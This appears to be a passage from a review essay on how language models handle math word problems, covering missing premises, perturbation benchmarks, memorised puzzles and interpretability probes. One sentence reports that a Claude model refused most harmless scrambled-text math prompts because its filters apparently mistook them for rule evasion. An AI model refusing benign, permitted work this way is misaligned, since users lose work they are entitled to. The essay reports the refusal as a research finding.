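Arguments based on how models generate text have also predicted their abilities poorly. Davis wrote in *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* that as of May 2023 no AI could reliably solve elementary word problems, partly because a model produces one word at a time and so can't plan ahead or go back to correct errors. Two years later, o3 solved every standard problem in every attempt, even though it also produced its text token by token.

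The test results are better evidence, but they don't fit the conclusion well. Strohmaier and colleagues suggest that a model works with the given numbers if it can, and considers the real situation only when the problem is "not solvable otherwise". But in the planks problem, a model can multiply 4 × 2.5 to get 10 without thinking about saws. By the team's definition, contextual problems allow such a calculation. A solver that always took this shortcut would fail nearly all of them, but o3 gave acceptable answers 85% of the time.

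The models may have memorized some of those answers. The captain and planks problems have appeared in publications for decades, usually with an explanation of the trap. When GPT-3.5-turbo declined to answer a captain problem because the animals had nothing to do with the captain's age, it may have been repeating something from its training text. To guard against this, the team wrote new versions of the PISA problems, but they used the classic problems as published. Testing the models on new problems with the same traps would show how much of their success came from memory.

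The school-rules explanation could apply to models too. The instruction presented the text as a mathematical word problem, much as a lesson does for pupils. The team chose it to reflect how a student might use a chatbot, which is reasonable, but they tried no other instruction. The results therefore can't show whether o3 calculated because it didn't represent the situation or because it treated the text as an exercise. Presenting the same problems as practical requests, as in the telephone study, would help separate these explanations.

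Models have opportunities to learn such rules. Strohmaier and colleagues observe that the common problem sets have definite numerical answers and contain very few examples of refusing to answer. In *Word Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a short conference paper from 2025, they compare models with pupils and say that models could learn the "rules of the game" from typical structures and keywords. Earlier AI systems had learned the patterns so well that they still correctly answered 60% to 80% of the problems in two older sets when researchers removed the question.

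Models sometimes point out a fault in a problem and calculate an answer anyway. GPT-4.1 found that Jill had −3 peaches, remarked that this was unusual and kept calculating. The German children who asked whether to write down an impossible result did something similar. A written remark is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, but it does show that we can't judge from the calculation alone whether the model had the information it needed to object.

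### Questions with a missing premise

Strohmaier and colleagues expected newer models to overtake their results within weeks or months. More recent research has mostly moved from absurd questions to ordinary ones that lack a necessary fact. If the butter problem left out the price at the first shop, a reader would know only that the second shop charges 2 cents more, and could not work out the price of 4 sticks. A good solver should abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer, or ask for the price. (A solvable problem with an *extra* fact is a different test, because it does have a right answer.)

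*RealFin* (2026) removes a necessary premise from finance questions, so that the remaining premises no longer imply the original answer. Models often choose a definite answer anyway, as if they had filled the gap with a default assumption. If that assumption happens to match the deleted premise, ordinary scoring counts the answer as correct. In one experiment, the researchers therefore replaced the original answer with "None of the above", and models still frequently picked one of the other options.

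*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that a language model which should have abstained has often answered a different question from the one the user asked. If so, a calculated answer to an incomplete problem could come from a coherent situation model with an invented detail, rather than from ignoring the situation. The people in Paige and Simon's study who wrote an equation for a board that could exist, instead of the impossible one in the text, made a comparable mistake.

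The weakness persists in models that write long chains of thought. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with people on answerable and unanswerable questions. All seven were worse than people at abstaining. Their chains of thought were also at least as long on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones, although a solver who notices that a fact is missing can stop there.

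One likely cause resembles the pupils' experience at school. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) explains that developers increasingly train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers to complete problems, which gives the models no practice in recognising incomplete ones. Telling a model to look for missing premises did not make it reliable, much as warnings did little for children. The researchers instead created 120,000 incomplete problems for training, in which a model could ask for the missing fact, give an answer that depended on it, or abstain.

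*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained a model on one problem after deleting the sentence that stated an initial rate. The model then abstained more often on other unanswerable questions. Training on the complete problem left abstention close to its original level. If models failed to abstain because they could not represent situations, so little training should hardly have changed how often they abstained.

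The model serves as its own teacher in this method, and training has an effect only where the model guesses as a student but abstains as a teacher. So the model could already abstain under some conditions. A request to answer "a general question", with no question attached, also worked as a training example. It is hard to see how that could teach a model to represent the situation in a word problem. A change in how readily the model answers explains the result much better.

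A model that refused every question would score perfectly on unanswerable ones, so researchers who measure abstention also need to check that models still solve complete problems. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) did this after training two models on questions with missing premises. The training did not make them refuse difficult problems wholesale. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the share that a model solved at least once in eight attempts rose slightly, from 86.44% to 86.89% for a Qwen3 model and from 76.67% to 77.78% for a DeepSeek model. Both models' answers also became shorter.

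These results suggest that failing to abstain is at least partly a habit. They don't show that the language models have situation models, because a solver can detect a missing number without one, as STUDENT could. STUDENT would have had more trouble detecting that 10 planks was the wrong answer, since that problem supplies every number the obvious calculation needs.

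## Changing the surface while keeping the structure

Besides reversing keywords, researchers alter word problems by changing the names and numbers, reordering or rephrasing the sentences, adding irrelevant facts, or deleting the question. In a perturbation test, they make such a change in a controlled way and compare accuracy before and after.

A problem from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) can illustrate the main kinds of surface change. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

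| Change | The kiwi problem afterwards | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the question | The text ends with Sunday's picking | Ask what to find |
| Change the names | Maria picks pears | 190 |
| Change the numbers | 30 on Friday, 41 on Saturday | 131 |
| Reorder or rephrase | Saturday comes before Friday | 190 |
| Add an irrelevant fact | Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small | 190 |

A solver with a good situation model should handle every row correctly. As with the butter problem, new names and numbers don't show whether a solver is using a situation model or the shortcut. Deleting the question and adding an irrelevant fact are better tests of the shortcut.

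### Right answers to missing questions

Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, tested three specialised neural networks that read a problem and produce an equation. The networks had learned from one or two thousand school problems. The best of them solved 88.7% of one standard problem set and 82.2% of another. After the researchers deleted the questions from the test problems, the best scores were still 77.7% and 64.4%.

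A person could also solve some of these problems without seeing the question. If Jack had 8 pens and gave 3 to Mary, the question is probably how many pens Jack has left. The networks could only produce equations, so they couldn't indicate that the question was missing. They did use the question when it was included. On the problems that the best network couldn't solve without the question, it got 71.0% and 63.3% right with it.

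A second experiment is better evidence of a shortcut. The researchers built a network with no information about word order, so it couldn't distinguish "Jack gave Mary 3 pens" from "Mary gave Jack 3 pens". It still solved 77.9% of the first set and 51.2% of the second, usually by relying on a single word. In one problem, John delivered 3 letters at every house and visited 8 houses, and the network focused on "every" and correctly multiplied 3 by 8. When the problem instead said that he delivered 24 letters in all and asked how many houses he visited, the network focused on "every" again and wrongly multiplied 3 by 24 to get 72.

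Patel and colleagues argue that a keyword solver could do well on the existing tests, so high scores were weak evidence of anything better, though they don't claim that every solver works this way. They wrote SVAMP, a set of new problems based on 100 old ones. In one group, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. One version asks how many pens Jack has now (8 − 3 = 5) and another asks how many Mary has (5 + 3 = 8). In a third, Mary gives Jack 3 pens instead, and the question is how many he has (8 + 3 = 11). These small changes in wording change the calculation, so a network that had learned to subtract after "gave" would get two of the three wrong. The best network solved only 43.8% of SVAMP.

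That result no longer describes the leading systems, as o3's perfect score on standard problems shows. The lesson about test design still applies, because a score means little until someone has checked what a crude solver would get on the same problems.

### Irrelevant sentences and problem templates

Shi and colleagues (2023) made the test set GSM-IC by adding irrelevant sentences to problems from GSM8K. The sentences come from templates on topics such as a person's age, height or shoe size. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*. Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the solver must find Jessica's age. The irrelevant addition is that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica.

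The answer is 24 with or without the father. Yang and colleagues object that the added sentence is too easy to dismiss, since it introduces a new person whom the question doesn't ask about. It also makes the father implausibly young. Jessica was 4 twenty years ago, so he was 12 then and 14 when Claire was born. A solver who pictured the family carefully might stop to question the problem, while one who didn't would solve it without noticing.

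*System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) found that irrelevant sentences lowered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-70B-chat, a model from Meta, especially when they were on the same topic as the problem. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences didn't consistently help. Having it first extract the relevant parts of the text and then solve the problem from those raised accuracy by about 12% when the irrelevant sentences were random and 10% when they were on the same topic. So the model could often identify the irrelevant sentence when that was its task, but didn't reliably do so while solving the problem.

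Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, wanted a test that could produce any number of new problems. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, and gave each template conditions, for example that a division must leave no remainder. They generated 50 versions of each problem, checked ten per template by hand, and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had solved.

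They then tested 25 models, giving each eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. For the irrelevant-clause test, GSM-NoOp, they added to each template a statement that seems relevant but requires no operation. The table gives the percentage of problems that each of six of these models solved.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
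| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B-it (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Gemma2-27B-it (Google) | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

The paper's best-known figure, a drop of "up to 65%", is in percentage points and refers to Phi-3-mini. It matches the model's fall from 83.7% on the whole of GSM8K to 18.0% with the added clause. That fall includes the effect of the new names and numbers. With those changes alone the model scored 80.7%, so the clause itself lowered its score by about 63 points.

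Some of the published scores for the smaller models may be unreliable. The table lists identical scores for Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version on the new problems (74.6%) and with the irrelevant clause (18.6%), with the same margins, even though they scored 61% and 74% on the original 100 problems. Several other pairs match in the same way, which looks like a copying error. The OpenAI models have no such duplicates, and adding the clause lowered their scores by 15 to 38 points.

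### Five smaller kiwis

In the GSM-NoOp version of the kiwi problem, Oliver picks double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is still 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted 5 from Sunday's 88 and got 44 + 58 + 83 = 185.

A solver using the shortcut would tend to make this error. Direct translation tends to use every number in the text, including the 5, and "but" and "smaller" both suggest subtraction. In a situation model, the 5 is part of a description of the size of some of Sunday's kiwis. It doesn't affect how many there are, just as the colour of Tom's marbles doesn't affect their number in Kintsch's theory. Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed a similar pattern with discounts, which models often turned into multiplication whatever the context.

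The rest of the two solutions looks more careful. To find Sunday's number, both models doubled Friday's 44 rather than Saturday's 58. A keyword solver might do the same, but the solutions are at least compatible with a model that kept track of the three days and then mishandled one clause. o1-mini wrote that "we need to subtract" the smaller kiwis, without explaining why.

The model may have been guessing what the writer meant. People seldom mention a fact for no reason, and someone who hears that five kiwis were small might suppose that Oliver threw them out. The word "but" makes this reading more likely, because it seems to introduce a correction to the number before it. When Yang and colleagues had a language model write irrelevant facts for their test set, they told it to avoid "but", "however" and "though".

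Two other examples from GSM-NoOp are more open to this objection. In one, a café sells sourdough loaves at $9 and muffins at $3. The question is how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $90 − $30 = $60, since a donation doesn't change the bill. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items and answered $39. That is wrong if the question is about the bill. But the "if" makes the donation a condition of the question, so a reader could fairly take the question to be about the food that remains.

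In the other example, Liam buys school supplies that come to $291 at the stated prices. The solver has to find today's total, and is told to assume that inflation has raised prices and that everything was 10% cheaper a year ago. o1-preview wrongly took off 10% and answered $261.90. The problem is clumsily worded, but the stated prices are today's, so a reader who kept track of the two years would answer $291.

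The test therefore mixes clear errors with defensible readings, and Mirzadeh and colleagues don't report checking how people read the clauses. Two further results suggest that ambiguity doesn't explain all the errors. The researchers gave some models eight worked examples from other GSM-NoOp problems, with solutions that ignored the irrelevant clause. If the models had only misjudged what the writer wanted, the examples should have corrected them. Llama3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. However, these are small models and may be bad at learning from examples.

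*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compared irrelevant clauses with two kinds of neutral filler. Filler with no digits had no measurable effect, so the extra length wasn't the problem. Filler that included a number lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when models wrote out their steps and 7 when they answered directly. Clauses of the GSM-NoOp kind lowered it by roughly twice as much when models wrote out their steps and one and a half times as much when they answered directly. A stray number is evidently distracting in itself, as direct translation predicts, but a good part of the harm comes from what the clause seems to mean, which wouldn't affect a solver that only collected numbers.

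### Noise and larger numbers

When only the names and numbers change, the drops are much smaller, and chance can explain many of them. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each question, its scores on sets of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of about 4 points, or somewhat less if some questions are much easier than others. Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1% over the 50 sets, with a standard deviation of 3 points. This variation is no larger than we would expect from chance, though Mirzadeh and colleagues treat it as a sign of fragile reasoning.

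Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops would not be statistically significant under the assumptions of their critics, Ivanova and colleagues, but they reply that the results should not be judged against chance variation. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve every version of it and someone who doesn't should fail them all, so any switching between right and wrong answers is suspicious, even when the average stays the same. This argument has some merit, since Jiang and Zhai's results also showed that many answers can change while the average stays steady. But people make slips too. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they believe that human variation on such simple problems is extremely small, though they give no measurements.

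Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. The 50 versions of a problem share its difficulty and so aren't independent, and their analysis accounted for this. Only 8 of the 20 models had a significant drop.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new problems contain larger numbers than the originals, although the 2024 paper had stated that the range doesn't increase significantly. After they adjusted for this, the drop was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight remaining models. One of the four was Microsoft's Phi-2, whose drop seems to have come from arithmetic errors, because it disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the calculations. In only two of the eight models were patterns learned from training data the only explanation they found.

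A comparison based on 100 original problems can easily miss a difference of a few points, so a statistically insignificant drop doesn't prove that there was no drop. Most of the 25 models in the original study did better on the old problems than on the new ones, but these results aren't independent, because every model faced the same 100 old problems. If those happened to have easier numbers, nearly every model would do better on them.

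The effect is small for newer models. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model from Anthropic, 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. It solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions. In 18 pairs it solved only the original, and in 5 only the altered version. The pairs aren't independent, because they come from only 100 templates and the errors are concentrated in a few of them. If they were independent, a split as uneven as 18 to 5 would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

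Kutakh also had the model write programs instead of sentences. This didn't help, though it should have if arithmetic was causing the errors. With programs, the model solved only the original in 31 pairs and only the altered version in 14. On one template, which described corn and a kind of pastry in a convoluted way, it failed 9 of the 11 altered versions when writing programs and 2 when writing sentences. Such errors arise when the model interprets the text, before any calculation.

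None of this explains the models' errors on problems with irrelevant clauses. Długosz and colleagues left that test out of their study, and the drop in GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% is far too large to be noise.

### Newer models and harder tests

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on irrelevant facts. Golsefid started from the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic and altered them to increasing degrees, for example by adding more distracting sentences or typing errors. Other language models checked each alteration, and 4,473 of 5,673 passed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with more weight on the heavily altered problems.

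| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rephrased | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing errors | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Irrelevant sentences seriously hurt only GPT-4o-mini's performance. They made almost no difference to Phi-4-mini, although it was the weakest of the four models on unaltered problems, so resistance to distraction doesn't simply follow general ability. Rephrasing did little harm to any model's performance. The conflicting instructions, such as a command to disregard the problem's method, hurt all four models, but they test which instructions a model follows more than how it interprets a word problem.

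GPT-4o-mini appears in both studies. Its score fell by 38 points in GSM-NoOp and by about 21 in Golsefid's study, though the comparison is rough because the prompts and scoring differed. One likely reason for the smaller fall is that Golsefid's checks excluded added sentences that seemed to affect the answer, which would have removed cases like the donated loaves. The remaining effect was still substantial, though this is only one model.

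The same study also included questions with impossible premises. The three larger models flagged the impossibility only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise mostly calculated a number, much as pupils do with the captain's age. Phi-4-mini flagged it 47% of the time. But Golsefid had instructed every model to return a final numerical answer, even though these questions have none.

None of these four models is among today's strongest. In April, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested better ones in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, using problems from AIME, a demanding US competition for high school students. They transformed the text in 13 ways. Some changes were mild, such as putting "not not" before a word. Others involved writing every word backwards, alternating the letters of two different problems, or laying the text out in a zigzag on a grid. For all but the mildest, the prompt explained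 the rule and told the model to recover the original problem before solving it.

Average accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, it fell by 47% for a Qwen3 model and 53% for Nvidia's Nemotron-7B. It fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus because Claude refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. These refusals lowered Claude's score but aren't evidence of how it solves problems.

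Many of the open models' failures come from misreading the text. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked across the grid in rows and 65% when it snaked up and down in columns. The mathematics was the same, so the difference must come from recovering the text. Scrambling the letters also breaks familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. Golikov and colleagues call the transformations trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they didn't test any people, and a person without pen and paper would surely struggle.

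To get around this, they also gave models several ordinary problems in a row and scored only the last one. The open models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. This test distracts the model with irrelevant material, most of which the model wrote itself, without requiring it to decode anything.

Some leading models also lose accuracy after milder changes to olympiad problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on one geometry problem fell from 100% to 60% after rephrasing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 60% to 30% on another problem after typing errors were added. Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 60% to 20% when the names were changed and, separately, when an irrelevant fact was added.

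These figures are much less alarming than they look, because each is for one problem and the competition's organisers picked them to show that their alterations can mislead a model. Four of the nine examples come from a single model on a single problem. The round percentages suggest about ten attempts at each version. If so, a fall from six correct answers to three would often happen by chance. A fall from ten to six is less likely to be chance, unless it was picked from many comparisons. The examples show which failures to look for, but not how common they are.

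### Memorised puzzles

If a model has seen a problem with its solution, it can give the right answer without using a surface shortcut or a situation model. Changing the problem while keeping its structure is one way to detect this. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* tested models this way on well-known probability paradoxes. Models solved most of the classic versions almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised the same problems with new stories. The effect of memory may be larger than this, because some of the stronger models still recognised the original problems.

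Changing the structure while keeping a familiar surface is more revealing. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that doesn't hide it. The contestant should then switch to the remaining door, which wins two times out of three. In the paper's altered version, the doors hide a car and two sheep. The contestant wants one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire who would pay a great deal for it. The host, who doesn't know that this sheep is special, opens at random one of the other doors that hide a sheep, revealing the ordinary one.

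Now the contestant should stay, as we can see by imagining six games:

- In two, the contestant has picked the billionaire's sheep, so the host has to show the ordinary one.
- In two, the contestant has picked the ordinary sheep, so the host has to show the billionaire's.
- In two, the contestant has picked the car, and the host shows each sheep once.

The host shows the ordinary sheep in three of the six games, and in two of those three the contestant already has the right door. Several models still gave the classic answer, which is to switch. They had evidently matched the doors and the host to the classic puzzle. This resembles direct translation, except that the whole story prompts the answer instead of a single keyword.

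The altered puzzle is also hard for people, many of whom get even the original wrong. The same models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on a set full of such traps. Without human scores on that set, we can't tell whether 59% is poor.

A perturbation test can also become too easy if models have memorized its problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues published the GSM-Symbolic templates and data in 2024, although Kutakh writes that the problems have never been on the internet. A model from 2025 or later could have trained on the published data, so a high score might reflect either better reasoning or memorization, as with GSM8K. Testing the model on new templates would distinguish the two.

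### How people handle irrelevant information

Irrelevant details trouble people too. Passolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto (1999), cited in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* (2024), linked poor problem solving to intrusions in working memory. An intrusion occurs when someone trying to recall the important details recalls an irrelevant one. Even good solvers don't completely ignore useless numbers. The adults in Roth's experiment took longer to reject an unsolvable problem when its pointless subtraction was harder.

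These findings suggest that an irrelevant clause would lower people's accuracy, especially that of weaker solvers, but they don't show by how much. Mirzadeh and colleagues, Golsefid, and Golikov and colleagues all compare models with an imagined competent person, and none reports testing real people on the altered problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the results of a grade-school student with real understanding wouldn't vary as models' do when the names change. That may be so, but the pupils who added up sheep and goats are a reason to be careful about predicting what schoolchildren will ignore.

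*Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024) shows how to include people. It divided 125 versions of combinatorics problems into five packs of 25, with the kinds of variation spread evenly, and gave each pack to seven Ukrainian participants aged 13 to 18 with experience of mathematical competitions. However, it compared people with models using only the best model and the top five participants in each group. This is reasonable for comparing experts with models, but it leaves out the weaker solvers, whose errors would be the most useful comparison here.

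A proper control for GSM-NoOp would be easy to run. Researchers could give the kiwi, bread and inflation problems to schoolchildren and adults, with and without the added clauses, and ask those who used the extra number why. The question about donated loaves would be a bad test if most adults also answered $39. If nearly all of them answered 190 to the kiwi question, a model's answer of 185 would be a failure that needs explaining.

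### Proofs of open problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised in 2024 that language models can't reason logically and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. This is now hard to defend as a claim about language models in general. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s.

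The models could not have copied these proofs, because nobody had written them before. The models surely drew on known techniques, as mathematicians do. But combining them into a proof that experts had failed to find for decades is reasoning by any ordinary standard. It also requires keeping track of many objects and the relations between them, which is much of what a situation model does for a word problem.

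Models that can write proofs may still not build a situation model when they read a word problem about kiwis. A proof shows what a model can do with a great deal of computation on a problem where no shortcut works. On an easy problem a shortcut usually does work, so a model may use it even when it could reason through the problem. People also rely on a familiar method when they could reason the problem out, as Luchins's water-jar experiment showed.

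Failures also count differently in the two kinds of evidence. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems and produced solutions or progress on 372. The thousands of unsuccessful attempts hardly detract from that remarkable result. In a perturbation test, every failure lowers the score because a competent solver should get each problem right every time. A very capable solver can also make elementary mistakes. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

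## What can be read from a model's internal computation

Every test so far has compared answers or written solutions, which are only indirect evidence of how a model got from the text to its answer. With an open-weight model, researchers can also record the computation in between and change parts of it, which lets them look directly for a plan or a situation model.

### Layers, attention heads and the residual stream

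A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it then updates in a series of steps called layers. Each layer reads the list and adds to its numbers. This running list is called the residual stream. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a score for every possible next token.

Each layer contains attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, for example from the "5" in "Alice has 5 apples" to the end of the question. MLPs then process the information at each position separately. A model therefore depends on attention heads to bring together facts from two sentences.

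### Probing, patching and ablation

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from the residual stream, such as whether a problem mentions ducks. If the probe beats chance on new problems, the information is present at that layer and position in a form that a simple formula can extract, but the model may not use it. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because it could be at another position or in a more complicated form.

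Activation patching tests whether information affects the answer. Suppose that a person in one problem has 5 apples and buys 3, and in another has 5 and eats 3. Researchers run the model on the first problem and save its residual stream. They then run it on the second and, at one layer, overwrite the residual stream with the saved one. If the answer changes from 2 to 8, something in the saved numbers caused the change. A common measure is:

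effect = (patched score − original score) / (donor score − original score)

The scores measure how likely the model is to give a particular answer, and the donor is the problem that supplied the saved numbers. An effect of 0 means the patch left the score unchanged, and 1 means it brought the score to its value on the donor problem.

Patching doesn't identify the information it moves. The two apple problems differ in their verb, operation and result, and any of these could be responsible for the patch's effect. Researchers deal with this by choosing pairs of problems that differ as little as possible and by patching at different layers.

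Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average value. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, studied older Llama models on sentences like "42 plus 34 is equal to". Fewer than 5% of the attention heads had much influence on the answer, and these mostly attended to numbers and operators. Removing the important components lowered accuracy by about 70%. This result shows that the model needs the components but not what they do, since removing something that supports all of its language processing would also ruin its arithmetic. A good ablation study therefore also removes an equal number of other components for comparison and examines the kinds of errors that follow.

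### The operation before the numbers

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, first separated two skills needed to reach a final answer, writing the expression and calculating its value. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The researchers asked models either for the answer, $10, or only for the expression, 12 × 50/60. Without a chain of thought, models were much better at writing the expression than at calculating its value.

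Chain of thought mostly helped with calculation. Across four models, it raised accuracy at evaluating ready-made expressions by 58.7 percentage points on average. It raised accuracy at writing expressions by 17.6 points when the problem used numbers and 6.7 when it used letters. This may help explain why chain of thought widened the gap between consistent and inconsistent problems in the 2024 keyword test. If it corrects arithmetic errors but not misread comparisons, misreadings will make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

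The researchers then patched Llama-3 8B, a model with 32 layers, as it answered simple problems in a single step. In one example, the donor problem required 5 + 3 = 8 and the receiving problem 11 − 7 = 4. The effect depended on the layer:

- At layers 13 and 14, the patch made the model more likely to answer 18.
- At layers 15 and 16, 18 became less likely and 8 more likely.
- By layer 18, the model was strongly inclined to answer 8.

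The answer 18 comes from applying the donor's addition to the other problem's numbers, 11 and 7, and is not the answer to either problem. The patch at layers 13 and 14 must therefore have transferred the operation without the numbers. The numbers reached the end of the text two layers later, and the calculation followed.

The same thing happened when the donor problem contained letters. Patching from a problem whose answer was x − y into one that required 5 + 3 made the model favour 2 over 8. Patching worked about equally well when the two problems told unrelated stories. The model evidently had a general representation of subtraction that it could apply to any pair of numbers.

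That is still compatible with direct translation. Cheng and colleagues give inferring "+" from "buys" as an example of abstraction, but a keyword solver also picks an operation from a word, then puts in the numbers and calculates. A solver with a situation model would choose an operation before calculating too. Patching between "buys" and "eats" can't distinguish the two solvers, because the verb suggests the right operation in both problems.

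### Arithmetic by many small rules

The calculation itself looks much less like a schoolbook procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how models including Llama-3 8B complete bare arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". One neuron (a single value inside an MLP) responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Many such small increases add up to give 158 the highest score.

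About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule that a person could describe. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums where the rule applied, and by less on other sums. The researchers call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

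The rules concern only calculation, the last of the four levels from text to answer, so they are not evidence that models solve word problems by shortcuts. A person who has modelled the butter problem correctly may still get 4 × 67 by recalling that 4 × 70 is 280 and taking off 12. Similarly, a model could represent a situation well and then calculate by heuristics. The study used no word problems, so it doesn't show how the model selects subtraction.

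### Four stages in Llama-3.3-70B

The most detailed account of a model solving ordinary multi-step problems is *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, the 2026 paper in which Zhongdi Qu and Carla Gomes compared irrelevant clauses with neutral filler. They illustrate their account with a GSM8K problem in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The problem asks how much she earns per day.

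| Stage | Ends at layer | What the stage produces | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | 22 | Some of a daily supply is used, and the rest is sold | Probes can no longer detect names |
| Operation planning | 36 | (x − y − z) × u | Patching |
| Operand binding | 40 | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | Probes and patching |
| Computation | 80 | 18 | Probes can detect the answer |

To find the boundaries, Qu and Gomes took 1,200 problems that the model solved without writing any steps and recorded the residual stream at the position just before the answer. They measured how similar it was between problems from different templates and between problems from the same template, which differed only in names and numbers. At layers 22 and 36, only problems from different templates became less alike. At layer 40, problems from the same template also began to diverge, as expected if their different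 numbers had just reached that position.

The probe results matched three of the four boundaries. Accuracy at detecting names and objects, such as "Janet" or "ducks", fell from 0.78 to 0.53 at layer 22 (chance is 0.5). Operators became easier to detect at about the same layer. Accuracy for the numbers in the calculation jumped from chance to 0.77 at layer 40, and accuracy for the final answer rose from chance at layer 40 to 0.93 at layer 80. The researchers tested each probe on templates it had not been trained on, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the stories.

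This evidence comes only from the 24% of problems that the model solved without writing steps; it solved 95% when it wrote them. When the researchers repeated the measurements after a written solution, they still found the change at layer 22. The later changes were harder to see because the solution already contained the numbers and the answer.

### Patching the plan

A plan has no single correct form (x − y − z is equivalent to x − (y + z)), so no probe could confirm what happens at layer 36. Qu and Gomes therefore used patching on pairs of problems in which the longer one had an extra clause that required another operation. In the problem about Oliver's kiwis, the extra clause might be that he gives away 10 on Monday, which changes the answer from 190 to 180. They padded the shorter problem with a clause that required no calculation, to make both the same length.

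In the first experiment, they overwrote the residual stream at every token of the longer question with the one from the shorter question, then had the model write a solution. Below layer 22, the patch had its full effect of 1.00, as if the model had been given the shorter question. By layer 36, the effect was only 0.21, apparently because attention heads had already copied the information it needed about the operations to later positions.

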